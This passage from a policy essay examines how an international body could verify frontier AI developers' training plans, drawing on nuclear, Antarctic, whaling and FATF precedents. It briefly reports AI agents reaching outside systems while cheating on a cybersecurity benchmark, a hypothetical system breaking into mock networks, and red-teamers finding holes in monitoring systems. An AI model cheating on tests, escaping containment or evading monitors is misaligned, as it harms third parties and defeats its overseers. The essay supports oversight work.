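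Training begins on day 48. Sixty days later, the system breaks into six of the ten networks, and Quillon's head of security halts the run. The company now has to submit a revised plan, and this time the reviewers can ask for tests on an actual system.

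## How could the body check that a plan is complete and is being followed?

In the example, the reviewers learned from Quillon itself that its system had broken into six of the ten mock networks. The company could have falsely reported only four, left the programming stage out of its plan, or run another project elsewhere without submitting a plan.

The body would therefore have three jobs: confirming that a submitted plan is true and complete, detecting projects that nobody submitted, and confirming that developers carry out its recommendations. Being good at one would not make it good at the others. For example, an audit of a submitted plan may catch a false statement without revealing a separate project that the developer never mentioned.

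| Evidence | What it is best for | Main weakness | Usable in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of computing use | Comparing the size of a run with the plan | The developer keeps the records | Yes, if the developer cooperates |
| Site visits | Confirming that chips, locks and network barriers exist | Software can change once the visitors leave | Yes, with consent |
| Independent testing | Checking claims about a checkpoint or its containment | Testers find only what they look for | Yes |
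| Resident evaluators | Noticing what a plan leaves out | They are few, and the host sets the terms | Early trials at two companies |
| Incident reports | Showing where a plan's assumptions failed | The developer must notice the incident and admit it | In some places |
| Protected whistleblowers | Revealing hidden projects and false statements | Employees risk their jobs and lawsuits | In some places |
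| Satellite images and power data | Locating large data centres | They do not show what the chips compute | Yes |
| Logs kept by the chips | Finding undeclared training runs | Chips would need new, tamper-resistant functions | No, still research |

### Is the submitted plan true?

Outside reviewers already check developers' written claims, though so far these have mostly concerned existing models. In 2025, Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review a report on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage its work. The evidence included test results, the behaviour of deployed models and trials with *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to misbehave to study the problem. When METR reviewed a February 2026 report on the automation of AI research, it also received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according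 to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and METR tried to indicate which of its conclusions depended on such evidence.

Reviewers can find contradictions this way, such as the gap between Quillon's chips and its stated total. They are much less likely to notice an omission, because the developer chooses which documents to hand over and nothing shows that one is missing. A company that wanted to deceive its reviewers probably could.

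A plan can also be wrong when nobody is lying. Before the July incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI would honestly have written in a plan for its test that the agents could not reach outside systems. The agents did reach outside systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. During those four days, a reviewer could not have learned what had happened from OpenAI, even if it answered truthfully.

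Reviewers therefore need to attack a developer's safeguards as well as read about them, a practice known as *red-teaming*. Very few people are needed to do this today. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, sent one researcher each to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that they also found several vulnerabilities. The body would probably learn more by testing containment before every large run than by only asking for longer plans.

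### Projects that nobody submitted

A data centre as large as Quillon's is hard to hide. If each of its 200,000 chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site needs 280 megawatts, about as much as 230,000 American homes use on average. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and the electricity supplier knows who is buying the power. But it is hard to tell from either source whether the chips are training a new system or answering customers' questions.

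Suppose a company owns a million chips like Quillon's. A run of 10²⁶ operations, which triggers a review in the example, takes about 2.9 million chip-days, so the company could finish it in 100 days with 29,000 chips, about 3 per cent of its total. To detect the run from electricity use alone, an inspector would have to account almost perfectly for the electricity used by the other 97 per cent.

Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed a more direct method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep enough information about its declared runs to prove which one had produced each snapshot, and inspectors would look for snapshots that matched no declared run. They would need to examine few chips. If 3 per cent of the chips hold evidence of a hidden run, a random sample of *n* chips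 misses it with probability 0.97ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent for a sample of 100. The method also requires a register of chips, since a company could otherwise train secretly on chips the inspectors did not know about.

Today's chips keep no such records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Some of the technology does not exist yet, and researchers have not tested all of it against someone determined to cheat. A body founded in the next few years would therefore depend mainly on people and on intelligence gathered by governments.

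Any of the many employees involved in a large training run could report that it is missing from the register. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy recommendations, calls for secure channels through which employees can report risks to the appropriate government offices, and for protecting those who do. After the November elections, Wiblin wrote in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* of signs that large majorities in Congress might support whistleblower protection for AI staff and mandatory incident reporting, neither of which is federal law yet.

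Reporting to an international body would be riskier still for an American. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It does not list international organisations. Even if it did, an employee who reported that their employer had ignored a non-binding recommendation might have no protection, because ignoring one is not a violation of law.

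Hidden projects in a rival country are the hardest to check, and talks between the United States and China have not got as far as inspections. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed safeguards for military AI in *Advancing human control of military AI*, published by Brookings. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants only humans to be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang wants red lines around nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has endorsed the reported measures, and none of them would let either country inspect the other's data centres.

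The official channel is no better as a means of checking. In September, the two governments agreed on a dialogue and a line for reporting incidents, but neither includes verification or enforcement (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). A government can use a hotline to explain an incident, but the other side can't use it to check whether the explanation is true. A hotline also works only if someone answers, and Chinese officials refused American calls about the balloon incident of February 2023.

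Testing methods may be an easier subject to start with. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Xiao suggests that the two countries discuss AI evaluation and safety testing together. Sun lists verification and distrust among the obstacles to talks on nuclear weapons and AI, and recommends cooperating on less sensitive subjects. If Chinese and American testers used the same test for hacking ability, each side could at least interpret the other's published results. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has an institution that combines technical testing with authority over national security. Even with a political agreement, it would not be obvious whose staff should receive the inspectors.

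### Did the developer carry out the recommendations?

This job is often easier, because the reviewers know what to look for. They asked Quillon for an extra test on day 60 and no internet connection during the second stage of training. A tester can attend the test, and an engineer can try to reach an outside address from inside the training environment, preferably more than once and without notice. If Quillon says it has halted the run, its power use should fall, unless it is using the chips for other work.

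Someone has to check afterwards that the developer has made the changes it agreed to. After the pilot at OpenAI, the company told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards on its production systems. The two organisations said they had not verified this. This is normal for a pilot, but a review body that stopped there would know only that the developer had accepted its recommendations.

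Regular filings would help between visits. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have developers report confidentially to the US government every quarter on the automation of their own research, and report material changes within four business days. The shorter deadline matters more for training runs. Quillon's chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days, so a run large enough to trigger a review could begin and end between two quarterly reports.

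The body also has to decide in advance what counts as failing to comply. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* says nobody knows which US agency is responsible for checking whether companies keep the commitments they made in 2026, or what would count as breaking them. Cato mainly worries that officials could use this vagueness to punish companies arbitrarily, but it would also make it harder for an international reviewer to establish whether a developer had complied.

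Incident reports give reviewers another way to learn that a safeguard has failed, although current reporting requirements have gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the Act's definition of a serious incident fits frontier models badly and can exclude incidents that cause no physical damage. The European Commission's guidelines partly fill this gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its infrastructure. In the United States, Reuters's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents.

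Investigating an incident takes more than reading a report about it. According to Tom's Guide, METR's proposed method includes reading the AI system's transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. An outside body that received only a two-page summary could do none of this.

### Access for reviewers, and the secrets they would see

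Reviewers often most need the details that a developer most wants to protect. A full description of the training method could save a competitor months of work. A list of weaknesses in a developer's containment is useful to anyone who wants to steal the model, including a foreign intelligence service with an employee in the review body. Companies already worry that evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA.

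One remedy is to keep everything on the developer's premises. In the OpenAI pilot, the two researchers worked under escort and used company devices that never left the building. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. Nuclear inspectors have accepted tighter limits. When Brazil opened its enrichment plant at Resende to the IAEA in 2004, it kept the centrifuges behind panels, and inspectors concentrated on the uranium going in and coming out. An AI developer could similarly show reviewers its test results, network connections and computing records without revealing the model's design. But the host controls the building, the equipment and the time available, and reviewers cannot take a suspicious result to a colleague elsewhere for a second opinion.

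*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who stay longer, working inside a company with much of an employee's access, as government examiners do in the largest banks. Amodei promised in September to admit them to Anthropic, and Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard.

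In October, Anthropic also gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This is the most extensive access of any case described here, but six people can read only a fraction of what a frontier developer produces. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team this size would spend most of its capacity keeping up. He considers the arrangement a pilot and would judge it by whether the number of evaluators grows with the models' capabilities.

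OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors in October, after a dispute over its dismissal of three employees. It said they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC article. Whoever is right, the dispute could discourage employees from talking to evaluators, who learn less if employees are unsure what they may say. Written rules on permitted conversations would be an easy improvement. UA.News reported that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

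National institutes could do the checking for the international body. They already employ testers and can protect classified information, so the body could receive their conclusions without handling the secrets itself. But this arrangement can break down if an institute loses early access to models. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access, the first time it had left the institute out of such testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI launched further models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which relayed reporting by Politico, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold them from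 the institute until US authorities had tested them.

A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so the policy may have been newer than the official suggested, or it may have allowed British testing once the Americans had finished.

The administration reversed its position in October. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change and credited a summit with King Charles for helping to secure it. Asked whether the access would last,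 Narayan said that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Since the institute could not insist on access, an international body that relied on the institute would have been unable to check those models either. A treaty could prevent this by requiring the developer's home state to allow access, but only if that state joined.

Relying on the developer's own national institute would avoid the problem of foreign access, but the developer's government could then obstruct the testing. The American testing centre, CAISI, was reportedly under a stop-work order for much of a crisis over powerful models earlier in 2026, and its staff could not communicate with other government agencies, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. A government that wanted to protect a favoured company could hinder testing less visibly by understaffing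 its institute. The body would therefore need the right to send someone to watch the tests or repeat some of them.

Teams of mixed nationality would make it harder for one government to shape the result. Since the early 1990s, a joint agency has sent Argentine inspectors to nuclear plants in Brazil and Brazilian inspectors to plants in Argentina. But the two countries had similar things to inspect, and neither feared that the other would use a visit to overtake it. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. According to NDTV Profit, the Trump administration also blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. A Chinese reviewer is therefore unlikely to be allowed to work at an American laboratory soon. Reviewers from third countries that both the American and Chinese governments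 trust are more realistic, though such countries may be hard to find.

Finally, reviewers can publish a conclusion without the data behind it. Two recent arrangements with METR set very different terms for publication. After the pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. At Anthropic, METR can publish without the company's permission. Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may say what kind of material it removed and whether it agrees with the removal, so a government reading the findings will know where the gaps are.

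The body could also publish its rules, including the threshold for review, while keeping its test questions secret. Developers would then know when they need a review but would find it harder to train a system to pass the tests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests this approach for an American framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. She notes that export controls on encryption have long combined public thresholds with classified assessment methods.

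A new body would probably do best to have national institutes run the tests on the developer's premises, with at least one reviewer from another member state present. The body would then publish its conclusion and a list of what it could not check. This requires no new technology, but it does require the consent of the developer's government.

### How much checking is enough?

An advisory body can work with limited access, because a developer it wrongly criticises can publish a reply and carry on. False reassurance is the greater danger, since a favourable finding on an inaccurate plan could help a company win over customers or regulators. The body would need to question developers, test their containment and checkpoints, and check later whether they had followed its recommendations. It could start without a reliable way to find hidden projects, as long as it never presented its list of projects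 as complete.

Binding decisions need stronger evidence. At the price used in the example, an unjustified halt would cost Quillon nearly $10 million a day in idle chips, so the company would presumably contest it. Reviewers would have to preserve records, document how they obtained them and let the company challenge the result. They would also need a right of access that continues if the developer or its government stops cooperating, because that is when they are most likely to need it.

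Binding decisions also give developers a much stronger reason to hide whole projects, because hiding one could let them escape an order to stop. If they could ignore the body's recommendations, they would gain little from hiding a project beyond avoiding delay or bad publicity. Competitors that stop will also want proof that everyone else has stopped, and at present the body could provide it only for declared projects at known sites. For secret projects, it would have to rely on employees who speak up and on intelligence that governments choose to share. To check that one declared system has been cut off from the internet, the body needs only an engineer on site who can test the connection. To check a limit on all large training runs, it would need something closer to Shavit's chip logs, or inspectors with much wider access than any developer has yet granted.

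## When are non-binding recommendations followed?

A body that only gives advice could start work with the checks available today, but developers might ignore it whenever its advice cost them money. Older institutions that can only advise have had mixed results. Governments have rewritten their banking laws to get off a list with no legal force. Russia, however, drilled into an Antarctic lake after other governments had found its environmental evaluation inadequate.

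### The case for starting with advice

Governments agree to advice more quickly than to obligations. In February 2026, 86 countries signed a non-binding declaration at an AI summit in Delhi. Free Malaysia Today reported that the United States was among them, although it had refused to sign the previous year's declaration in Paris. It also reported that the head of the US delegation said in Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", so the United States would not have signed a binding text.

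Part of this advantage disappears if developers must submit their plans and wait for the review. Those duties are binding even if the findings are only advisory, so they need a treaty or national laws. The United Nations could set up a voluntary body by resolution, as it did with its scientific panel, but that body would see only the plans developers chose to send.

More countries are also willing to join a body that only gives advice. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Russia and Switzerland proposed making international safety standards and peer reviews compulsory for nuclear power. *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015) reports that China, India and the United States rejected the idea as an intrusion on their sovereignty. All three remain in the existing treaty, which relies on reports and questions. An AI body without the United States and China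 would have few frontier projects to review, so it has even more reason to avoid terms they would refuse.

Reviewers will also make mistakes, and they can easily withdraw bad advice. In the Quillon example, they first proposed a limit that the company's existing product already exceeded, and corrected it within 16 days. If a treaty had contained that limit, changing it might have taken years. A few years of advice would show how often the reviewers were right before anyone had to obey them. It would also give them practice at reviewing, which very few people outside the companies now have. The body's powers could grow later, as happened when states made the International Civil Aviation Organization's voluntary safety audits compulsory.

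### How advice changes conduct without legal force

Review has some of its effect before the reviewers write anything. A developer that has to submit a plan must decide on its stopping condition and on who can halt the run. *Nuclear Safety* (2010), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes a similar effect. American nuclear regulators told the GAO that regulators and plant operators have to think about even routine procedures because foreign colleagues will scrutinise their country's report.

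A standstill gives others time to act on the findings before the run starts. A board can ask questions, a regulator can call the company in, and engineers can make changes. But a standstill of fixed length gives the developer little reason to accept a recommendation, since the developer may start the run on the same day whether or not it accepts.

Rejecting a recommendation is more awkward when it has been published, especially under a *comply or explain* rule, which requires whoever rejects it to give public reasons. In the United States, the Secretary of Transportation must answer recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board in writing within 90 days. Britain has applied the same principle to the governance of listed companies since the 1990s. Companies can get around the rule with a stock paragraph about their special circumstances, so an AI body would have to insist on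 a response to the evidence in each recommendation.

Non-binding recommendations carry the most weight when others with power over the developer act on them. A national regulator could make a recommendation a licence condition. After an accident, a court could treat an ignored warning as evidence of negligence. An insurer could charge more or exclude the risk, an investor could ask for a lower price, and a government department could refuse to buy the system. A finding that a specific test has not been done is much more useful to all of them than a recommendation to "improve security".

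### Antarctic projects

The *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), usually called the Madrid Protocol, has a procedure much like the one in the Quillon example. Before building a station or drilling in Antarctica, a government or private operator must assess the environmental effects. If the effects are likely to be more than "minor or transitory", the responsible government must prepare a Comprehensive Environmental Evaluation.

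The government sends a draft to all other parties, which have 90 days to comment and must make it available to their own public. In 2021, for example, Australia invited comments on stations planned by New Zealand and Turkey, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Environmental evaluations of station proposals from Turkey and New Zealand* (2021). An advisory committee must also receive the draft at least 120 days before the parties' next annual meeting. The government may not decide to proceed until that meeting has had a chance to consider the draft, though this wait cannot exceed 15 months. The final version must address the comments and appear at least 60 days before work begins, but other parties cannot veto the project.

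By mid-2009, 19 projects had entered this procedure, but no government had cancelled or substantially changed one as a result. Russia's plan to reach Lake Vostok, under more than three kilometres of ice, was the most controversial. In 2003, reviewers found that the draft did not adequately describe the drilling technique, the plans for accidents or the alternatives, and the parties asked Russia to revise it. Russia replied that the comments were generic and that its own ministries would decide. It later assessed a 75-metre stretch of drilling separately, under the lighter procedure for projects with small effects. Its drillers reached the lake in February 2012, and drilling fluid contaminated the first samples of lake water.

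Criticism had more effect on how governments followed the evaluation procedure. In 1998, the United States completed its final evaluation of a new South Pole station before the annual meeting had finished discussing the draft. Nearly every other government objected, and the official list of evaluations omitted this one. In its next evaluations, the United States followed the procedure but still did not seriously consider abandoning the projects.

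One reason for this record is that by the time a draft circulates, the project usually has a budget, a supply plan and staff whose careers depend on it. The people who want the project also write the evaluation, and in many countries the agency that approves it will also run the station. A typical draft attracted substantive comments from at most six of the 28 governments with decision-making rights, and powerful countries often got an easier review than small ones.

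Conversations held earlier in planning seem to have worked better. The Czech Republic moved its planned station to a different island after informal talks with other governments, before it submitted a draft. In 2021, Australia abandoned a concrete runway near its Davis station, citing environmental and economic reasons, while its evaluation was still under way. Cost contributed to that decision, and the prospect of international review may have too. An AI body that first saw a plan after the developer had bought the chips and hired the team would have the same problem as the Antarctic committee.

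### Whaling permits

Under a 1946 convention, governments may issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. According to the American Society of International Law's *Australia v. Japan*, a government must show proposed permits to the Scientific Committee of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) early enough for its members to review and comment on them. The committee cannot refuse a permit, and when its members disagree, it generally does not adopt the majority's view.

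Japan used these permits after the Commission banned commercial whaling. Its first Antarctic research programme killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years, according to a summary of the International Court of Justice's 2014 judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)*. In 2005, a year before the committee completed its final review of that programme, Japan started a second one with roughly double the annual target for minke whales.

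Australia took Japan to the Court, which ruled by twelve votes to four in March 2014 that the permits did not qualify for the research exemption. Many of the Commission's recommendations had passed without Japan's support, and none prohibited killing whales when other methods were available. But the Court found that the parties had a duty to co-operate with the Commission and its committee, and therefore "should give due regard" to recommendations that they assess non-lethal methods (ICJ's *Whaling in the Antarctic*). Japan was free to reject the advice, but the judges found no evidence that it had studied whether such methods were feasible when it set its targets, and this contributed to its defeat.

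The Court also found that Japan had met its duty to submit the permits for review. A government can evidently comply with a submission rule for years while paying little attention to the replies.

The judgment itself was binding. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season, and the IWC said in *Resolution 2014-5* (2014) that the Court's reasoning should inform decisions on future permits. In late 2015, however, Japan returned with a new programme to kill 333 minke whales a year, although an expert panel had said the proposal did not demonstrate a need to kill them. Japan had also withdrawn its consent for the Court to hear disputes about living marine resources. In December 2018 it announced it was leaving the convention. It resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019 and stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

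The programme therefore continued through nearly three decades of review, until a single judgment interrupted it and led to a smaller programme. The reason the Antarctic hunt finally ended is less clear, because the hunt was expensive and demand for whale meat had fallen. The Court could rule against the programme only because the convention already contained a binding ban with a research exemption. A treaty that only asked AI developers to submit plans would give judges much less to enforce.

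### Peer review of nuclear safety

Governments negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and it entered into force in 1996. Every three years, each party reports on how it regulates its nuclear power plants. Other parties send written questions, and a group of countries discusses its members' reports and agrees on challenges and suggestions for each member. The treaty has no penalties and, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, no verification provisions.

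The parties take much of this seriously. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026) counts 5,481 written questions before the April 2026 meeting, about 96 per cent of which received an answer on time. It also reports poor participation. Of the 98 parties, 13 sent no report, 11 sent theirs late and 33 asked no questions. The poor participation is less worrying because none of the 13 that sent no report operates a nuclear power plant, though China, which has dozens of reactors, was among those that reported late.

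There is less evidence that these reviews improve safety. In 2010, almost all the countries that answered GAO's survey considered the Convention useful, and officials from China and Pakistan credited it with helping make their regulators more independent. But only 32 of 64 parties completed the survey, and governments have reasons to praise a treaty they take part in. Half of the respondents thought the lack of any measure of progress made the Convention less useful. Hibbs also concludes that the Convention's success cannot be quantified.

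Japan is the most troubling case. A year before the Fukushima accident, Japan stated in its national report that it had implemented the Convention. Hibbs judges that, in retrospect, Japan was not meeting the standards for an independent regulator or for plant siting. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Peer reviewers in Vienna could question what Japan had written, but they had no inspectors to check it.

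Advice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had little effect either. An IAEA team reviewed Japan's regulatory system in June 2007 and reported its findings in *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007). After the accident, another IAEA team told Japan to ensure that its regulator was independent, repeating the agency's 2007 advice, according to The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011). A Japanese regulator later said that the 2007 team had also raised a problem with inspections and that Japan had never acted on it (Associated Press, *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law*, 2016).

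The 2016 team repeated the point about inspections, and this time Japan acted. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a follow-up mission found a new inspection programme with increased powers. Since the earlier advice, Japan had suffered a meltdown and created a new regulator outside the old ministry. The accident probably explains most of the change, but the earlier advice gave the reformers a tested list of what to fix. Developers might similarly ignore an AI body's recommendations on containment until an incident made them urgent. The recommendations would then be useful, but only if people could recover from the incident.

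Confidentiality is also a problem for this kind of review, because voters and lenders can't press a government to act on findings they haven't seen. But about two thirds of GAO's respondents opposed letting the public watch the meetings, and some said that privacy had made national reports more comprehensive. By the 2026 meeting, only 12 parties had put their reports on the IAEA's public website.

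### A list that banks take seriously

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its 40 Recommendations are not a treaty. Teams of assessors from other countries study a state's laws, visit for interviews, and rate both the rules and how well they work. A state with poor ratings normally has a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF may add it to the list of states under "increased monitoring", known as the grey list, and agree with it on a public action plan with deadlines. The state leaves the list after another team visits and confirms the reforms.

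States work hard to get off the FATF's grey list. Pakistan, which was listed in 2018, completed 34 action items before the FATF removed it in October 2022. The FATF has publicly identified more than 100 jurisdictions as needing reforms, and most have since made them and left the process.

The economic pressure comes from banks, which face fines under their own countries' laws if they handle criminal money. They therefore ask more questions about payments from a listed country or stop doing business there. The European Union keeps its own list of high-risk countries, which largely follows the FATF's, and requires banks to run extra checks on dealings with those countries. The FATF can thus rely on binding rules that other authorities enforce.

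In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, or about $23 billion for an economy of $300 billion. They compared capital flows in 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017 and used machine learning to choose which other influences to control for.

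That figure is suspiciously large, since many developing countries receive less than that in a normal year. Listed countries often have other problems that put investors off, and statistical controls cannot capture all of them. An earlier study by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, which used records of international bank payments, found that listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments, with limited evidence of wider effects on trade. The list very probably has a cost, but 7.6 per cent of GDP is a poor basis for predicting the effect of a similar AI list.

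Governments can also satisfy the assessors on paper. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that most were much less effective in practice. Powerful states have less reason to fear being listed. In 2016, assessors gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, but the FATF did not list it. In 2021 Congress passed a law to fix the problem, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting under it.

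Copying this method for AI would require an equivalent of the banks. The best candidates are cloud providers, chip suppliers, insurers and large customers, but several of the biggest cloud providers also develop frontier AI or own shares in companies that do. Grey-listed countries also need foreign money, whereas investors have been competing to fund the leading AI developers. A bad review would have to worry those investors more than the prospect of the developer falling behind a rival does.

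### What AI companies did with their own promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would state what level of risk the company considered intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level.

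Three of the 20 signatories had already published such a framework when the Seoul summit opened. By METR's count, twelve had one by March 2025, including a draft from xAI, and eight did not. Most of the new frameworks appeared shortly before the Paris deadline, so the commitments almost certainly sped some of them up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks during 2025, so the deadline did not start a steady increase.

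The companies had published twelve frameworks, but the contents were weak. In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Almost none of the frameworks put a number on the risk the company would tolerate or specified a capability at which it would pause development, which could be the most expensive commitment for a company to keep.

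Compliance was also uneven on simpler matters. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the first safety documentation weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. In another 2025 assessment, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the White House in 2023. The average was 53 per cent overall but only 17 per cent for protecting models from theft. The assessment counted only what companies had disclosed, so a firm with good but secret defences would have scored badly.

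In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise, which was to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. Although the new policy weakened the commitment to pause, it increased disclosure by introducing regular public reports on risk.

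Critics could fairly say that Anthropic dropped the pledge as it was becoming relevant. Anthropic's argument also has some merit, because a company that pauses alone is the only one set back while its rivals catch up. Yet Anthropic later delayed its next model when no pledge required it to. Whether a company has made a written promise is evidently a poor guide to what it will do, so a review body should not count policies as compliance.

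The Seoul frameworks have gained some legal force. Under a California law in effect since January 2026, large developers must publish a framework and follow it. They may still weaken it, but they must publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. This is close to a "comply or explain" rule, and a company could still give as its reason that its competitors are moving too fast for it to stop.

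### Do states accept only advice that costs them little?

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this objection more generally, arguing that states comply with most treaties because most treaties ask for little more than states would have done anyway. High compliance may therefore mean that the rules are undemanding. The Delhi declaration fits this description. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called it "another round of generic voluntary promises" and took American support for it as evidence that the industry approved.

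The objection is right about much of the record. Antarctic programmes accepted more paperwork and kept their projects, Japan kept its whaling programme, and AI companies published frameworks without firm limits. But it does not explain why Pakistan spent four years on reforms it had previously neglected. Advice can become hard to ignore when outsiders act on it, even if it was easy to accept at first. Stuart Russell, who signed October's open letter, told AFP in Delhi that governments should develop binding commitments from the voluntary ones. They would need to do so deliberately, since none of the cases here suggests that advice becomes binding by itself.

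An AI review body should therefore measure its influence from the beginning, but acceptance rates are a poor measure because they include changes developers had already planned. Suppose the body makes 50 recommendations in a year and developers adopt 40. If they had already planned 30 of those changes, the review led to at most ten of the 20 that were not already planned. To identify which changes were already planned, the body could ask each developer to deposit its internal safety plans with an auditor before the review starts. The auditor would compare the plans with the recommendations afterwards.

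Adopting a recommendation is stronger evidence of the body's influence when the change is harder to make, so one postponed training run counts for more than ten extra paragraphs in a plan. The body could record the chips, staff time and delay that each change required, and report separately on the most demanding ones. If developers adopted nearly all the easy recommendations and almost none of the demanding ones, that would support extending to AI the argument by Downs and his colleagues that compliance is often high because agreements require little change.

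To help rule out coincidence, reviewers could check whether developers of similar projects just below the threshold for review made the same changes. If a serious incident or a new law affected everyone, both groups should improve. The body could also randomly select some minor recommendations to publish immediately and others to publish six months later, to learn whether publicity makes developers act sooner. With perhaps 20 plans a year, the results would be rough for several years, but still better than a survey of members' opinions.

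### What an advisory body would need

Timing should come first in the design, because reviewers need the plan while the data centre is still under construction and the developer can change the project cheaply. Even small amendments would also need review, or a developer could split a risky project into harmless-looking pieces, as Russia did with its drilling.

The law of the developer's home country should require the developer to submit its plans and observe the standstill, even though the findings are not binding. The standstill could end only when the developer has answered every recommendation in writing and named an executive responsible for the answers. The developer could still reject the recommendations, but failing to answer them would prolong the standstill, whereas a fixed 42-day wait ends whether or not the developer answers.

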